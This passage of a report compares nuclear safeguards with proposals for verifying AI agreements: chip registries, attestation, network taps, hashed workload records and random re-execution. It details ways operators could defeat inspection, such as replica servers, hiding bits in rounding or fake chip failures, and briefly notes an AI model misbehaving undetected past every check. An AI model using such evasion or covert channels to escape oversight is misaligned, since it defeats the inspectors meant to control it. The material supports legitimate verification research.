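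In return, the plant can expect fewer routine inspections and less disruption overall. The best-documented gain in the 2014 guide comes from the transfer of spent fuel to dry storage at reactor sites. Inspectors used to be present throughout these transfers. If a crane broke down, they went back to the office or waited on site for days or weeks until it was fixed. The agency replaced their constant presence with cameras, remote monitoring, mailbox declarations and unannounced inspections. Operators no longer had to wait for an inspector before moving fuel, and they could assign their escorts to other work. The guide reports "considerable" savings for everyone involved. A fuel fabrication plant probably has less to gain, since its inspectors weren't there continuously even under the old system.

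The holding time takes up storage space and delays urgent orders, though a wait of one to three working days is much easier to manage than the week the organisers first wanted in Columbia. Daily reporting is easier for a plant that already keeps its accounts on a computer, but it can produce more data than either side can comfortably handle, so the IAEA recommends agreeing in advance on exactly what to send. The reports also save the operator some effort during inspections, because inspectors can choose their sample from data they already have and finish sooner.

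An inspection date is harder to keep secret when more people have to prepare for it. In the 1993 trial, the inspectors could keep the date to themselves until they reached the gate. If a national inspector has to travel to the plant, that inspector and whoever books the trip need to know beforehand. Either could leak the date, and a leak two days ahead gives the plant as much warning as two days' official notice. The national authority can avoid this by delegating its role to someone already at the plant, but that person may work for the company under inspection.

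Reducing the IAEA's inspection work doesn't necessarily reduce the national authority's. Japan's own inspectors normally attend at the same time as the agency's. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, they spent 1,638 person-days on inspections of all kinds of nuclear facilities in 2019, compared with 1,729 the year before.

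## Proposals to declare AI chips and check them by inspection

Governments may one day agree to limit how companies develop powerful AI models, and each would then want evidence that the others were complying. Researchers studying this problem mostly propose starting with the hardware. AI developers train and run their largest models on specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100, which cost about $30,000 each in 2025, and a large project uses thousands of them for months. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that chips are easier to control verifiably than AI's other main inputs, data and algorithms, because chips are physical assets.

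Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can also keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and the number of calculations in a training run roughly indicates how capable the model will be.

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They recommend tracking the chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, most of which probably hold no AI chips. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a violator may not need a conspicuous building.

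### What an operator could declare

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 IAEA tools and looks for AI counterparts. One tool is the physical inventory listing, which itemises all the nuclear material at a plant by type, quantity, form and location, and records any changes since the last report. For AI, she proposes a "Hardware Inventory Report", in which an AI developer or data center operator would list all the hardware in use at a site: chips, host processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. The report would go privately to a central authority, because companies might cooperate more readily if the authority kept the details confidential.

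Inspectors who only want to count AI chips could manage with less information. They would need each chip's type, serial number, server, rack and building. To keep the list current, the operator would have to report arrivals, moves, repairs and removals, much as the staff in South Carolina reported the births, changes, deaths and shipments of fuel assemblies.

Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they don't stick to pipes or turn into scrap powder. A data center that starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 500 and removes 200 should have exactly 10,300. If ten are missing, the operator can't attribute the shortfall to measurement error.

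But an annual list would miss chips that leave and come back. An operator could lend 2,000 chips to a secret project after a stocktaking in January and retrieve them before the next one, and the two lists would match. Fuel plants can also borrow assemblies to pass an inspection, but the chips would have done months of useful work while they were away. Inspectors therefore need some way to check what happens between stocktakings.

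Krawec rates her proposal's feasibility as low because it needs a central body with the power to make companies report, and no such body exists. She gives a high feasibility rating to a public database of news and other open sources about AI, which independent researchers could build without anyone's consent.

Her rating may be too pessimistic for countries that buy American chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, already requires some approved data centers to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The bureau can demand this because it controls access to the chips. But it couldn't make China report chips made in China, and other countries would be unlikely to accept it as the inspector of American data centers, so Krawec's objection still holds for an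 agreement between rivals.

Secrecy is probably a smaller obstacle. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider declaring who owns chips less sensitive than declaring what the chips do, because a list of chips contains none of a company's models or code. An enemy could use the list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

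### Counting chips and watching the doors

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to verify such a list with existing technology. Countries report where their AI data centers are and how many chips each one holds, and keep a registry up to date. Inspectors then visit and check that a random sample of the listed chips is present. If visits are too rare to catch operators moving chips in between, inspectors can point their own cameras at the chips and monitor everything that passes through the doors. The START nuclear arms treaty is a precedent for that kind of monitoring.

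Inspectors could also compare a site's electricity use with its declaration. According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. A site that declares 10,000 H100s should therefore draw about 13 megawatts, and one that draws 16 megawatts might have more than 2,000 undeclared chips. The comparison is much harder if a site mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with ordinary computers.

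Researchers disagree about how close these measures are to being ready:

| Source | Measure | Rating | Basis of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krawec | Compulsory hardware reports | Low feasibility | No central body can demand them |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip registry and physical count | High feasibility, under a year | Very strong political will |
| Ansari | Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Existing technology |
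| Ansari | Chip registry | Near-term | Engineering work, but no fundamental research |
| Brundage and colleagues | Two highest levels of AI audit | Not yet feasible | Auditors can take little on trust |

In Scher and Thiergart's ratings, "high" means only that they know of no major technological hurdle. They also generously assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call the estimates quick and preliminary and have low confidence in most of them. Ansari's reservation about inspection is that visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

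*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Ansari. It defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and calls the top two "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Ansari notes that this level includes short-notice inspections of physical facilities, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring.

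The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different tasks. Inspectors could already visit a data center and read serial numbers. To rule out every significant deception, they would also have to establish that the chips are genuine, that nobody has tampered with them, and what they have been used for. Short-notice visits could therefore start long before the fourth level is achievable.

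Someone would still have to carry out the visits. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully solve the problem. Private auditors could make some of the visits, but the United States has no system for accrediting them.

### Replicas with real serial numbers

Inspectors who rely on labels are easy to fool. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. In October, Constantin (2026) reported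 in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that one of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, had pleaded guilty in the $2.5 billion case. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges.

The replicas are the AI equivalent of dummy fuel assemblies. A serial number identifies a chip only if nobody has moved the label, and Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers won't withstand a determined adversary. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to confirm that the equipment works, look for tampered labels and check the credentials of the people who meet them.

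They also suggest a stronger test, cryptographic attestation. Modern AI chips contain a secret key. An inspector can send a random number to a chip that is switched on, which the chip signs with its key. The signature shows which chip replied, so an empty box with the right label would fail the test. Attestation takes longer than reading labels, so inspectors could read many serial numbers and use attestation to confirm some of them.

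Attestation fails if someone extracts the chip's key, since another device can then answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure against a capable government with physical access. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security module in 2020, even though the module had a high security certification.

### A mailbox for a data center

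Avellar and Grunewald propose an inspection procedure in which the company uploads an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and its shipping and receiving logs. Inspectors, who may come unannounced, compare a random sample of chips with these records, take time-stamped photographs and report any discrepancies.

As at a fuel plant, the company would have to submit its inventory to the mailbox before it learned of a visit. Otherwise it could write the list to match what was in the building. Inspectors couldn't always catch this from the bureau's export records, which cover what suppliers have shipped over the years, not what a site holds now. The table combines the AI proposals with practice at nuclear plants and gives the origin of each step.

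| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| 1. The operator lists every chip by serial number, server and rack, and inspectors check the list. | Proposed for AI, except that the exact contents are inferred |
| 2. The operator enters every arrival, move, repair and removal in the mailbox before it takes effect. | Inferred from nuclear practice |
| 3. Removed chips stay on site for an agreed time. | Inferred from nuclear practice |
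| 4. Inspectors arrive unannounced on a random date. | Unannounced visits proposed for AI; random dates inferred |
| 5. The operator stops moving chips, and inspectors choose racks at random. | Random samples of chips proposed for AI; the rest inferred |
| 6. Inspectors compare serial numbers and test whether the chips are genuine. | Proposed for AI |

The second step is stricter than the practice in South Carolina and Ohio, where operators declared events afterwards. Data center staff could presumably comply, because a failed chip can stay in its server, switched off, while a technician files the entry. If inspectors found an empty slot that the mailbox listed as full, the operator couldn't blame a delay in filing.

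Arriving chips wouldn't need a holding period. Most will stay in the building for years, so inspectors can check them on a later visit, and keeping them idle would be expensive. Chips that leave would need one. Otherwise, an operator could report a working chip as broken and sell it the same day, before inspectors had a chance to check whether it was really broken and whether it was the chip named in the entry.

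Ordinary repairs would put few chips on the holding shelf. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would remove about 45 a year. During an upgrade, the operator might remove thousands of working chips at once. Smugglers would want these chips most, but holding them would be a much greater burden because there would be so many and the operator might want to resell them quickly.

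Inspectors also need to decide how to spread their sample over the racks. Suppose a site has 300 racks of 32 chips, and the operator has filled ten of the racks with replicas. If inspectors test every chip in ten racks chosen at random, they have only about a 29% chance of opening a rack of replicas. If they test one chip in every rack, they are certain to find a replica, and they need 300 tests instead of 320. Opening 300 racks takes longer than opening ten, but sampling whole racks would give the operator a reason to keep all the replicas together.

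As at fuel plants, inspectors have to give less notice than it would take to drive chips over from any site that could lend them. Cameras at the doors could record a late delivery.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose a random return request. An official picks a serial number, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Nobody has to travel to the data center, and the owner only has to remove a chip or two. But the notice is long, and the owner learns which chip the official has chosen before anyone examines it, which breaks one of the conditions for a trustworthy sample. Someone could fly a chip from southern China to Singapore well within 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier to make shipment from the wrong place harder, but a smuggler could carry the chip to the right country first. The request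 would work better against an owner who has sold the chips and can't get them back.

Inspectors could save their visits for suspicious sites if they had information from the chips all year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest measuring how quickly a chip responds to servers at known locations, which gives a maximum distance between the chip and each server. Anomalies would lead to video checks or visits. Physical inspection would still be useful, because an operator might manipulate the response times and the method can't locate a chip in a warehouse with no network connection.

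### Chips in the right place, doing the wrong thing

Even if every serial number matches and every chip is genuine, inspectors know only that the declared chips are where they should be. The operator may have used them for a prohibited training run, or may have more chips somewhere else.

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into three parts, starting from a framework that the IAEA uses:

- **Declared uses.** The operator reports what it has done with its chips. Inspectors have to establish that the report is accurate and that the reported activity follows the rules.
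- **Undeclared uses of known clusters.** All the chips are in place, but the operator has used some of them for work that it didn't report.
- **Hidden clusters.** The operator has chips that inspectors don't know about, either in a separate building or in a concealed part of a declared site.

A correct inventory helps with the second problem because inspectors can use it to work out how much computing they have to account for. Ten thousand chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day, and the operator should be able to explain how nearly all of them were used. But inspectors can't confirm that explanation from serial numbers, which don't show what workloads the chips ran. Harack and colleagues judge that countries couldn't verify rules on data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort.

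Better chip counting can therefore do little to raise the overall chance of detection if the other checks are weak. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors had a 90% chance of noticing missing chips but only a 10% chance of noticing an undeclared training run, the operator would leave the chips in place and use them for undeclared training.

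Visits to declared sites are even less help in finding hidden clusters. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA's early focus on facility inspections contributed to its failure to detect a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Inspectors can check a data center's design during construction to make sure it has no concealed rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, but to find a separate site they need to know where to look. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors would struggle to find a well-disguised or underwater data center, or a training run spread over many small clusters.

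Baker and colleagues put more weight on following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Chip declarations could also help track chips if inspectors had the serial numbers of every chip made and the mailbox entries from every data center, because they could then list the chips that nobody had declared. This method is an inference from the two proposals, and it would work only for chips whose manufacturers kept and shared complete records. Millions of AI chips already existed in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of them. Finding them would require sales records, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

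The inspectors' workload would also depend on how small a cluster they had to cover. Baker and colleagues concentrate on projects that use thousands of chips. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would cover much smaller clusters. It would prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100s provide, about $500,000 worth of chips, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips in those facilities and could make challenge inspections elsewhere to look for undeclared chips.

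Sixteen chips fill just two ordinary AI servers, so many universities and small companies would have to accept monitoring or move their hardware. Any inspectorate would struggle to visit every small site at random. Scher and Thiergart suggest concentrating the chips in fewer data centers, where the universities and companies could still own them and use them remotely.

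## Proposals to commit to workload records and audit random samples

After counting an operator's chips, inspectors need workload records to learn what the chips computed. These records list what each piece of hardware did and when. A large data center could produce billions of them a day, and many would contain trade secrets or customers' private messages. Researchers therefore propose that inspectors first receive only a cryptographic commitment to the records and later have a random sample checked.

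The commitment is a hash, a short code computed from the data with a public formula. Anyone with the data can compute the same hash, but in practice nobody can recover the data from the hash or find different data with the same hash. Once an operator hands over the hash of Monday's records, it can't pass off different records as Monday's when inspectors ask on Friday.

### Snapshots from inside the chip

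*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed building the record-keeping into AI chips to detect large training runs that broke agreed rules. The chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip at random moments, copy the part of the model stored on it, and save a hash of the copy where the operator couldn't change it. Random timing would keep the operator from loading a permitted model just before each snapshot.

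The operator would also keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would pick chips at random, look for tampering and read out the hashes, and the operator would have to produce a transcript that led to each hash. To test a transcript, the two sides would repeat short stretches of the training on a cluster they both trusted, starting from one saved copy of the model and checking whether the result was close to the next.

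The number of inspections looked manageable for the largest training runs. Shavit considered an operator with 100,000 H100s, each logging a snapshot every ten days on average, and a training run of about 10²⁵ calculations. About 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run within a month of its end. Covering ten million faster chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors; the IAEA had 280 in 2021.

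But Shavit had no proven way to rule out forged transcripts. Other researchers had already fooled an earlier version of the test, which was meant to stop outsiders from claiming someone else's model. An operator knows how its model was really trained, so it has more information to use in a forgery than an outsider does.

Since 2023, researchers have moved the record-keeping from the chips to the network cables, which allows monitoring of chips already in use. They have also extended the record-keeping to inference, the use of trained models to answer requests. They can now repeat some computations exactly, whereas Shavit expected only an approximate match.

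### One request through Cankaya's system

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the fullest version of this approach. The system is meant for rivals such as the United States and China, and assumes that neither side will trust a chip the other could have tampered with. The rules might allow only approved models and forbid uses such as fraud. Total computing time would reveal little about which models ran or what they were used for, so Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every workload.

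Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request goes to a group of a few hundred chips that can communicate with the outside world only through monitored cables. The request and the summary both pass through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable.

The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets. Its circuits are fixed, and it has no software for an attacker to rewrite. It does not detect where the contract begins or ends, so hashes of the contract, the summary, file transfers and other customers' messages all go into one stream.

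The hashes leave through an optical fibre. A splitter made of fused glass strands divides the light so that the operator and the inspectors receive identical copies. The tap adds no time stamps, because someone could hide a message in their last digits, so each side records when the hashes arrive. The operator also recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap is sending the inspectors nothing else.

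The operator keeps the plaintext (the readable traffic) or whatever it needs to reproduce the plaintext. It also records what the hashes refer to in a manifest, for example that one run of hashes covers a request and its answer and the next covers a file download. Without a manifest, inspectors would have to ask for long stretches of traffic and hope they contained something complete.

Weeks later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the sample includes those for the contract. They send these hashes through a one-way link to an isolated evaluation environment inside the data center. The operator feeds in the matching plaintext, the manifest entries and the settings needed to rerun the work. The environment contains at least three small computer clusters. The operator trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party supplies the third.

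Each cluster recomputes the hashes, pieces the request and the summary together, and compares them with the manifest. Then it reruns the model on the contract. The inspectors can run this heavy computation on ordinary AI chips they don't trust, controlled by a much simpler, trusted computer. The simple computer sends the chips the contract but withholds the recorded summary, so a compromised chip can't copy the expected answer.

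If the summaries match, software checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether the use was allowed. The clusters compare their results, and if these match, the environment releases an output. For a permitted request, the output could be only the hashes that the inspectors asked about, so that they learn that the record passed but nothing about the contract.

### When a check ends early

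A check can stop before that point for three reasons:

| What happens | Possible explanation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The operator supplies no plaintext, or its hash doesn't match | The operator lost, withheld or changed the data | The operator fails the challenge outright |
| Re-execution gives a different output | The declared settings were false, the equipment was faulty, or the workload wasn't what the operator claimed | Investigation |
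| The clusters reach different verdicts | One of them is faulty or compromised | No result leaves the environment, and an investigation begins |

The penalty for missing plaintext has to be strict, because otherwise an operator could claim to have lost every incriminating record. A mismatch in re-execution is harder to judge because an honest operator can cause one by recording the wrong software version.

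A disagreement between clusters could be an attack. If the inspectors made their cluster give a wrong verdict, they would learn one bit of information from the absence of a result, such as whether a particular word appeared in the text. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree in advance how many such faults to tolerate.

### How this compares with a mailbox

The hashes work like the sealed mailbox in South Carolina, because they lock in the evidence before the operator knows which part inspectors will check. The manifest is more like the operator's declaration, since it lists what each item is supposed to be.

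| | Fuel plant in South Carolina | Cankaya's system |
|---|---|---|
| What fixes the evidence | Entries in a sealed computer | Hashes held by both sides |
| Who creates it | The operator | A tap on the operator's cables |
| What describes the items | The same entries | The manifest |
| What starts a check | A surprise visit | A random challenge |
| How long the evidence lasts | Until workers pack the assembly | As long as the agreement requires |

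A fuel plant's operator can leave an item out of its mailbox declarations, but a network tap captures everything that crosses the cable. Inspectors can also check stored traffic from last year with software written this year, so a data center's operator has to commit to the traffic without knowing what future tests will detect.

The manifest could be a weak point because the hashes lock in the record of the traffic but not the operator's explanation of it, unless the operator also commits to the manifest. If the operator could write a manifest entry after receiving a challenge, it could try different explanations and settings until one matched the traffic. The remedy, as with nuclear mailbox declarations, would be to require a hash of each day's manifest before inspectors send any challenges for that day.

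### Declaring work before it runs

In Cankaya's system, the tap records a workload as it runs, so nobody has to announce it beforehand. This suits a chatbot, whose operator can't predict what customers will ask.

Training is easier to plan, and Shavit suggested that the operator commit to the training data and settings at the start of a run, with the chip logging the hash. Because the operator would have to do this before it knew what the snapshots would contain, it would find it much harder to invent a training history that ends at the right weights. This doesn't readily work for online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because much of the training data doesn't exist until the run is under way.

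An operator could also declare plans for inference without predicting individual requests. On Sunday, it might state which approved model each group of chips will run that week. If Wednesday's traffic looked more like training, inspectors could challenge that hour's records at once, and the operator couldn't later claim that it was a long-planned software test. The Swedish fuel plant gave inspectors a similar opportunity by declaring each week's work in advance. Declaring inference plans would extend the AI proposals, although one of Cankaya's sample rules comes close, since it would require approval of each model before use.

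Plans would change when chips failed or demand rose, so inspectors would have to accept amendments. An operator that amended its plan every hour would give inspectors little more than an ordinary log. A plan also can't show what actually ran, so it could supplement the taps but not replace them.

### Learning what normal work looks like

Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler alternative to having inspectors repeat every sampled computation. Inspectors get temporary access to the code running in a data center and use it to label the normal workloads. They match the labels with measurements taken at the same time, which gives them a baseline. They then give up their access to the code but keep watching the measurements. If the measurements drift from the baseline, the inspectors ask to see the code again.

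For example, a site's power use and the data traffic between its chips might follow one pattern when it answers customers and another when it trains a model. If a group of chips labelled "customer service" began to draw steady power day and night, inspectors would have a reason to return without first having to prove what had happened. They would use the measurements to decide when to investigate, much as the scales at the French enrichment plant help show when something needs attention.

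There is some evidence that measurements can separate the main kinds of work. In a demonstration Cankaya mentions, Hausenloy and Li gave an AI model data on chips' power, memory, clock speed, temperature and level of use. They had it judge whether the chips were training or running a model, and roughly how big that model was. But nobody in the demonstration had much reason to hide what the chips were doing. An operator that knew the baseline could slow its training or add useless calculations until the measurements looked normal. Honest operators also update their software often, and each update could shift the baseline.

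The choice depends on the rule being checked. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report lists verifying that tracked chips aren't doing large-scale training as one goal. A baseline could help a good deal with that, but it would be nearly useless for detecting that an approved chatbot was helping with a forbidden task, because the chips would do much the same work either way.

### Repeating a computation exactly

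Re-execution is useful only if repeating an honestly reported computation gives the same result. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. An AI chip splits large sums into pieces, and how it splits them depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size (the number of requests it handles together).

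*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if inspectors tolerate ordinary rounding differences, a cheat could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token (a word or part of a word). A site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 million bits a second in what looked like normal answers. At that rate, it could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

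*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that replaying a run gave identical results, down to the last bit, when the hardware model, software, number format, division of work between chips and batch size all stayed the same. Different chips of the same model also produced matching results. Most of these settings rarely change, so the operator mainly has to log the batch size, one whole number per step.

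The exceptions were some models with compressed weights. Cankaya traced the problem to software that lets several parts of a chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. The model Qwen 3 8B gave varying results with this software and stable results without it.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. In one test it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values in part of a small language model. Inspectors might therefore not need the same chips as the operator. But so far the program handles only fairly simple AI models, and most leading models have a more complicated design.

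Cankaya posted the working paper, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, on the forum LessWrong for criticism. One reader objected that exact replay would require every piece of software in a data center to behave predictably forever. The reader argued that a single update could break replay, and that operators would move their serious work to unmonitored chips to escape the burden. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives repeatable results, and that developers want repeatable results anyway because they make training more stable. The reader accepted the point for inference but not for training.

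Cankaya's experiments didn't cover training, where the software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Software can use a predictable order instead, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports doing so with little loss of performance. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that exactly reproduces a training run's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. These make up most of the arithmetic, but inspectors would have to repeat all the other steps too.

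It seems inspectors could check training by sampling without much computation, although the same reader argued that they couldn't because each step depends on the ones before. Shavit's saved copies let inspectors start in the middle and repeat one stretch, but each copy may take up terabytes. If the replay were exact, inspectors could also demand a perfect match at the end of the stretch, leaving less room for a forgery.

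### Faults that look like cheating

Inspectors can't tell from a failed check alone what caused it. The operator may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the inspectors' software may have misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya warns that the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every failure as a violation. But if they accept "technical problem" as an excuse, a cheater can use it too. The inspectors in Ohio had a similar problem with typing errors, but they could check the entries against scales and cameras.

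Cankaya proposes testing the system until both sides know its usual false alarms. The two sides would also agree on a series of steps, each revealing more information, until they establish either an error or bad faith. The working paper doesn't describe these steps.

A reader on LessWrong pointed out that a cheat could avoid detection without evading the samples, by keeping violations about as common as false alarms so that inspectors get used to dismissing both. Suppose that inspectors check 3,200 records a day and one honest record in 1,000 fails. They should expect about three false alarms a day, or about six alarms in total if the operator also falsifies one record in 1,000. Six alarms in one day is weak evidence of cheating, since about one honest day in ten would have at least that many. Over 30 days, however, the inspectors would see about 192 alarms instead of 96, which is very unlikely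 to happen by chance.

So inspectors could eventually tell that something had changed, if they knew the normal failure rate and it stayed steady. They still couldn't tell which failures were violations. An operator could also blame the increase on a new software version, sometimes correctly.

The difficulty is greatest when inspectors judge what a model was used for. A program can check unambiguously whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a conversation about chemistry was homework or a weapons project takes judgement. Cankaya proposes that AI models do much of this judging, but they would make mistakes, and someone might write messages designed to fool them. An agreement that relied on lists of approved models would give operators fewer excuses than one that tried to regulate every use.

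### Keeping secrets from both sides

Operators may object that the system gives a rival's equipment access to their most valuable data, while inspectors worry that the operator will sneak forbidden results past the tap. The system tries to address both concerns without a chip that both sides must trust. Avoiding such a chip matters because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding parts or changing its layout, and that this sabotage is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

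Both sides do have to trust simple optical equipment, such as splitters and one-way links, which they can examine. The operator can see everything the inspectors' tap sends out, and it passes the hashes through its own equipment to remove any signal hidden in the light or the timing. A second splitter lets the inspectors check that the operator hasn't altered the hashes.

The traffic must also be cleared of hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that an operator can't send a message by varying the gaps between them. Some parts of a packet have to be random for security, and the gateway overwrites these with numbers that neither side controls. To produce these numbers, each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

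The operator could still signal by pretending that a chip had failed halfway through an answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 real failures a day. If the operator could choose when each one occurred, it could send roughly 1,000 bits, about the length of a text message. That is far too little to steal a model but might be enough to report the answer to one important question.

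Leaks in the other direction are harder to tolerate because the evaluation environment handles readable customer data and entire models. Cankaya thinks even a few bits escaping to the inspectors could matter. Radio waves, sound and power lines can all carry signals out of a building, but the environment might fill only three server racks, so guards could protect it much more carefully than a whole data center.

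Harack and colleagues propose instead that both sides build and verify a separate data center to run the private checks. This would leave fewer sites to protect, but operators would have to send sensitive data to them. Cankaya prefers to keep the data inside the operator's buildings, so every monitored data center would need its own secure room.

### Training across several data centers

The taps work best when a group of chips can work while exchanging little data with the outside. A few hundred chips can often answer requests this way. A large training run may use an entire data center, with the chips exchanging far more data with each other than the outside cables carry. For such a run, inspectors would have to draw the boundary around the whole site or tap the much faster cables inside it.

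If the run extends over several data centers, its internal traffic also has to travel long distances between them. Another LessWrong reader asked whether Cankaya's system would forbid this, and suggested checking that every hash leaving one monitored site matched a hash arriving at another. Cankaya called such training a tricky edge case because of the volume of data and the difficulty of securing the links. Inspectors could treat each site separately and sample the traffic between sites, choosing links and times at random so that the operator couldn't predict them.

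Cankaya also expects single sites to become large enough that developers won't need to combine them for the main phase of training. This assumption is risky because developers are already getting better at splitting runs between sites, and an operator that wanted to avoid the taps would have an extra reason to split them.

### Is one catch enough?

The case for random sampling rests on what Cankaya calls a covert adversary, a cheat that will break the rules only if it expects to stay undetected. An openly hostile attacker can fail many times and try again. A covert one is exposed by a single failure, so inspectors don't have to catch every violation. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

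P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a sample of 3,000 gives the same assurance about the percentage of false records whether a site produces a million records a day or 17 billion. The larger figure is Cankaya's estimate for a site with 200,000 chips.

However, an operator may need to falsify only a small number of records, rather than a percentage of them. The last column below applies the formula to an operator that makes 1,000 forbidden requests among 17 billion.

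| Records checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | 1,000 false in 17 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.006% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.02% |

If the operator did this every day for a year, and inspectors checked 3,000 records a day, they would have only about a 6% chance of ever sampling a forbidden request. Random checks are therefore good at exposing large-scale violations, such as a secret training run that occupies many chips for weeks, but bad at finding a few dangerous conversations. Inspectors could do better by sampling suspicious traffic more heavily, but the operator might then learn what they find suspicious.

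The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it and that this counts as proof. Some of the readers' doubts were about the second assumption, because AI inspectors might raise many false alarms. Punishment also has to come in time, since an operator who expects to gain a decisive advantage within six months may not be deterred by the prospect of being caught a year after the violation.

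The working paper considers only human adversaries, but one reader raised the possibility of an AI model that misbehaves without its operator's knowledge. The model's traffic could pass every hash and replay check, because the records of its computation would be accurate. Threatening the operator with sanctions might not deter the model.

### Computing that never reaches a cable

A tap can't record work whose results stay inside the building. An operator could run a forbidden experiment, save the findings on the same machines, and wait. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway mainly stops operators from getting the results out.

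To close this gap, Cankaya suggests accounting for the chips' time, as inspectors might do with a chip inventory. Re-execution shows how much work the declared requests took, and a large amount of unexplained capacity would be suspicious. Inspectors could also order the operator to fill a machine's memory with random data, then demand pieces of it at short notice. If the machine can return any piece immediately, it has little room left for a hidden model. This check would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips and hours for their disks.

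The timing has to be very precise, because a server can read its own memory in about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a device on the network could tell the two apart. Like inspections of declared chips, these proposals would not reveal a data center that inspectors didn't know about.

### From simulation to hardware

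Replay is the best-tested part of the design. Cankaya estimates that repeating 3,200 typical requests a day would need the raw computing power of about three server processors. If 0.1% of requests are false, this would give a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. Imitating the exact rounding would raise the computing power needed at least tenfold, though the imitation program was a proof of concept that Cankaya hadn't tuned for speed.

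The gateway is less advanced, and Cankaya and colleagues have tested it only as a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a single data center cable can carry 100 billion. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed, but it uses a reprogrammable network switch. A treaty would probably need fixed circuits, which are harder to tamper with. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

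Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually remove the need for the evaluation environment. They let an operator prove mathematically that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the private data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a mid-sized language model over 2,048 tokens. That is slow but may be fast enough for a small random sample. The proofs don't yet reproduce the chips' rounding, so they would still leave some room for hidden messages.

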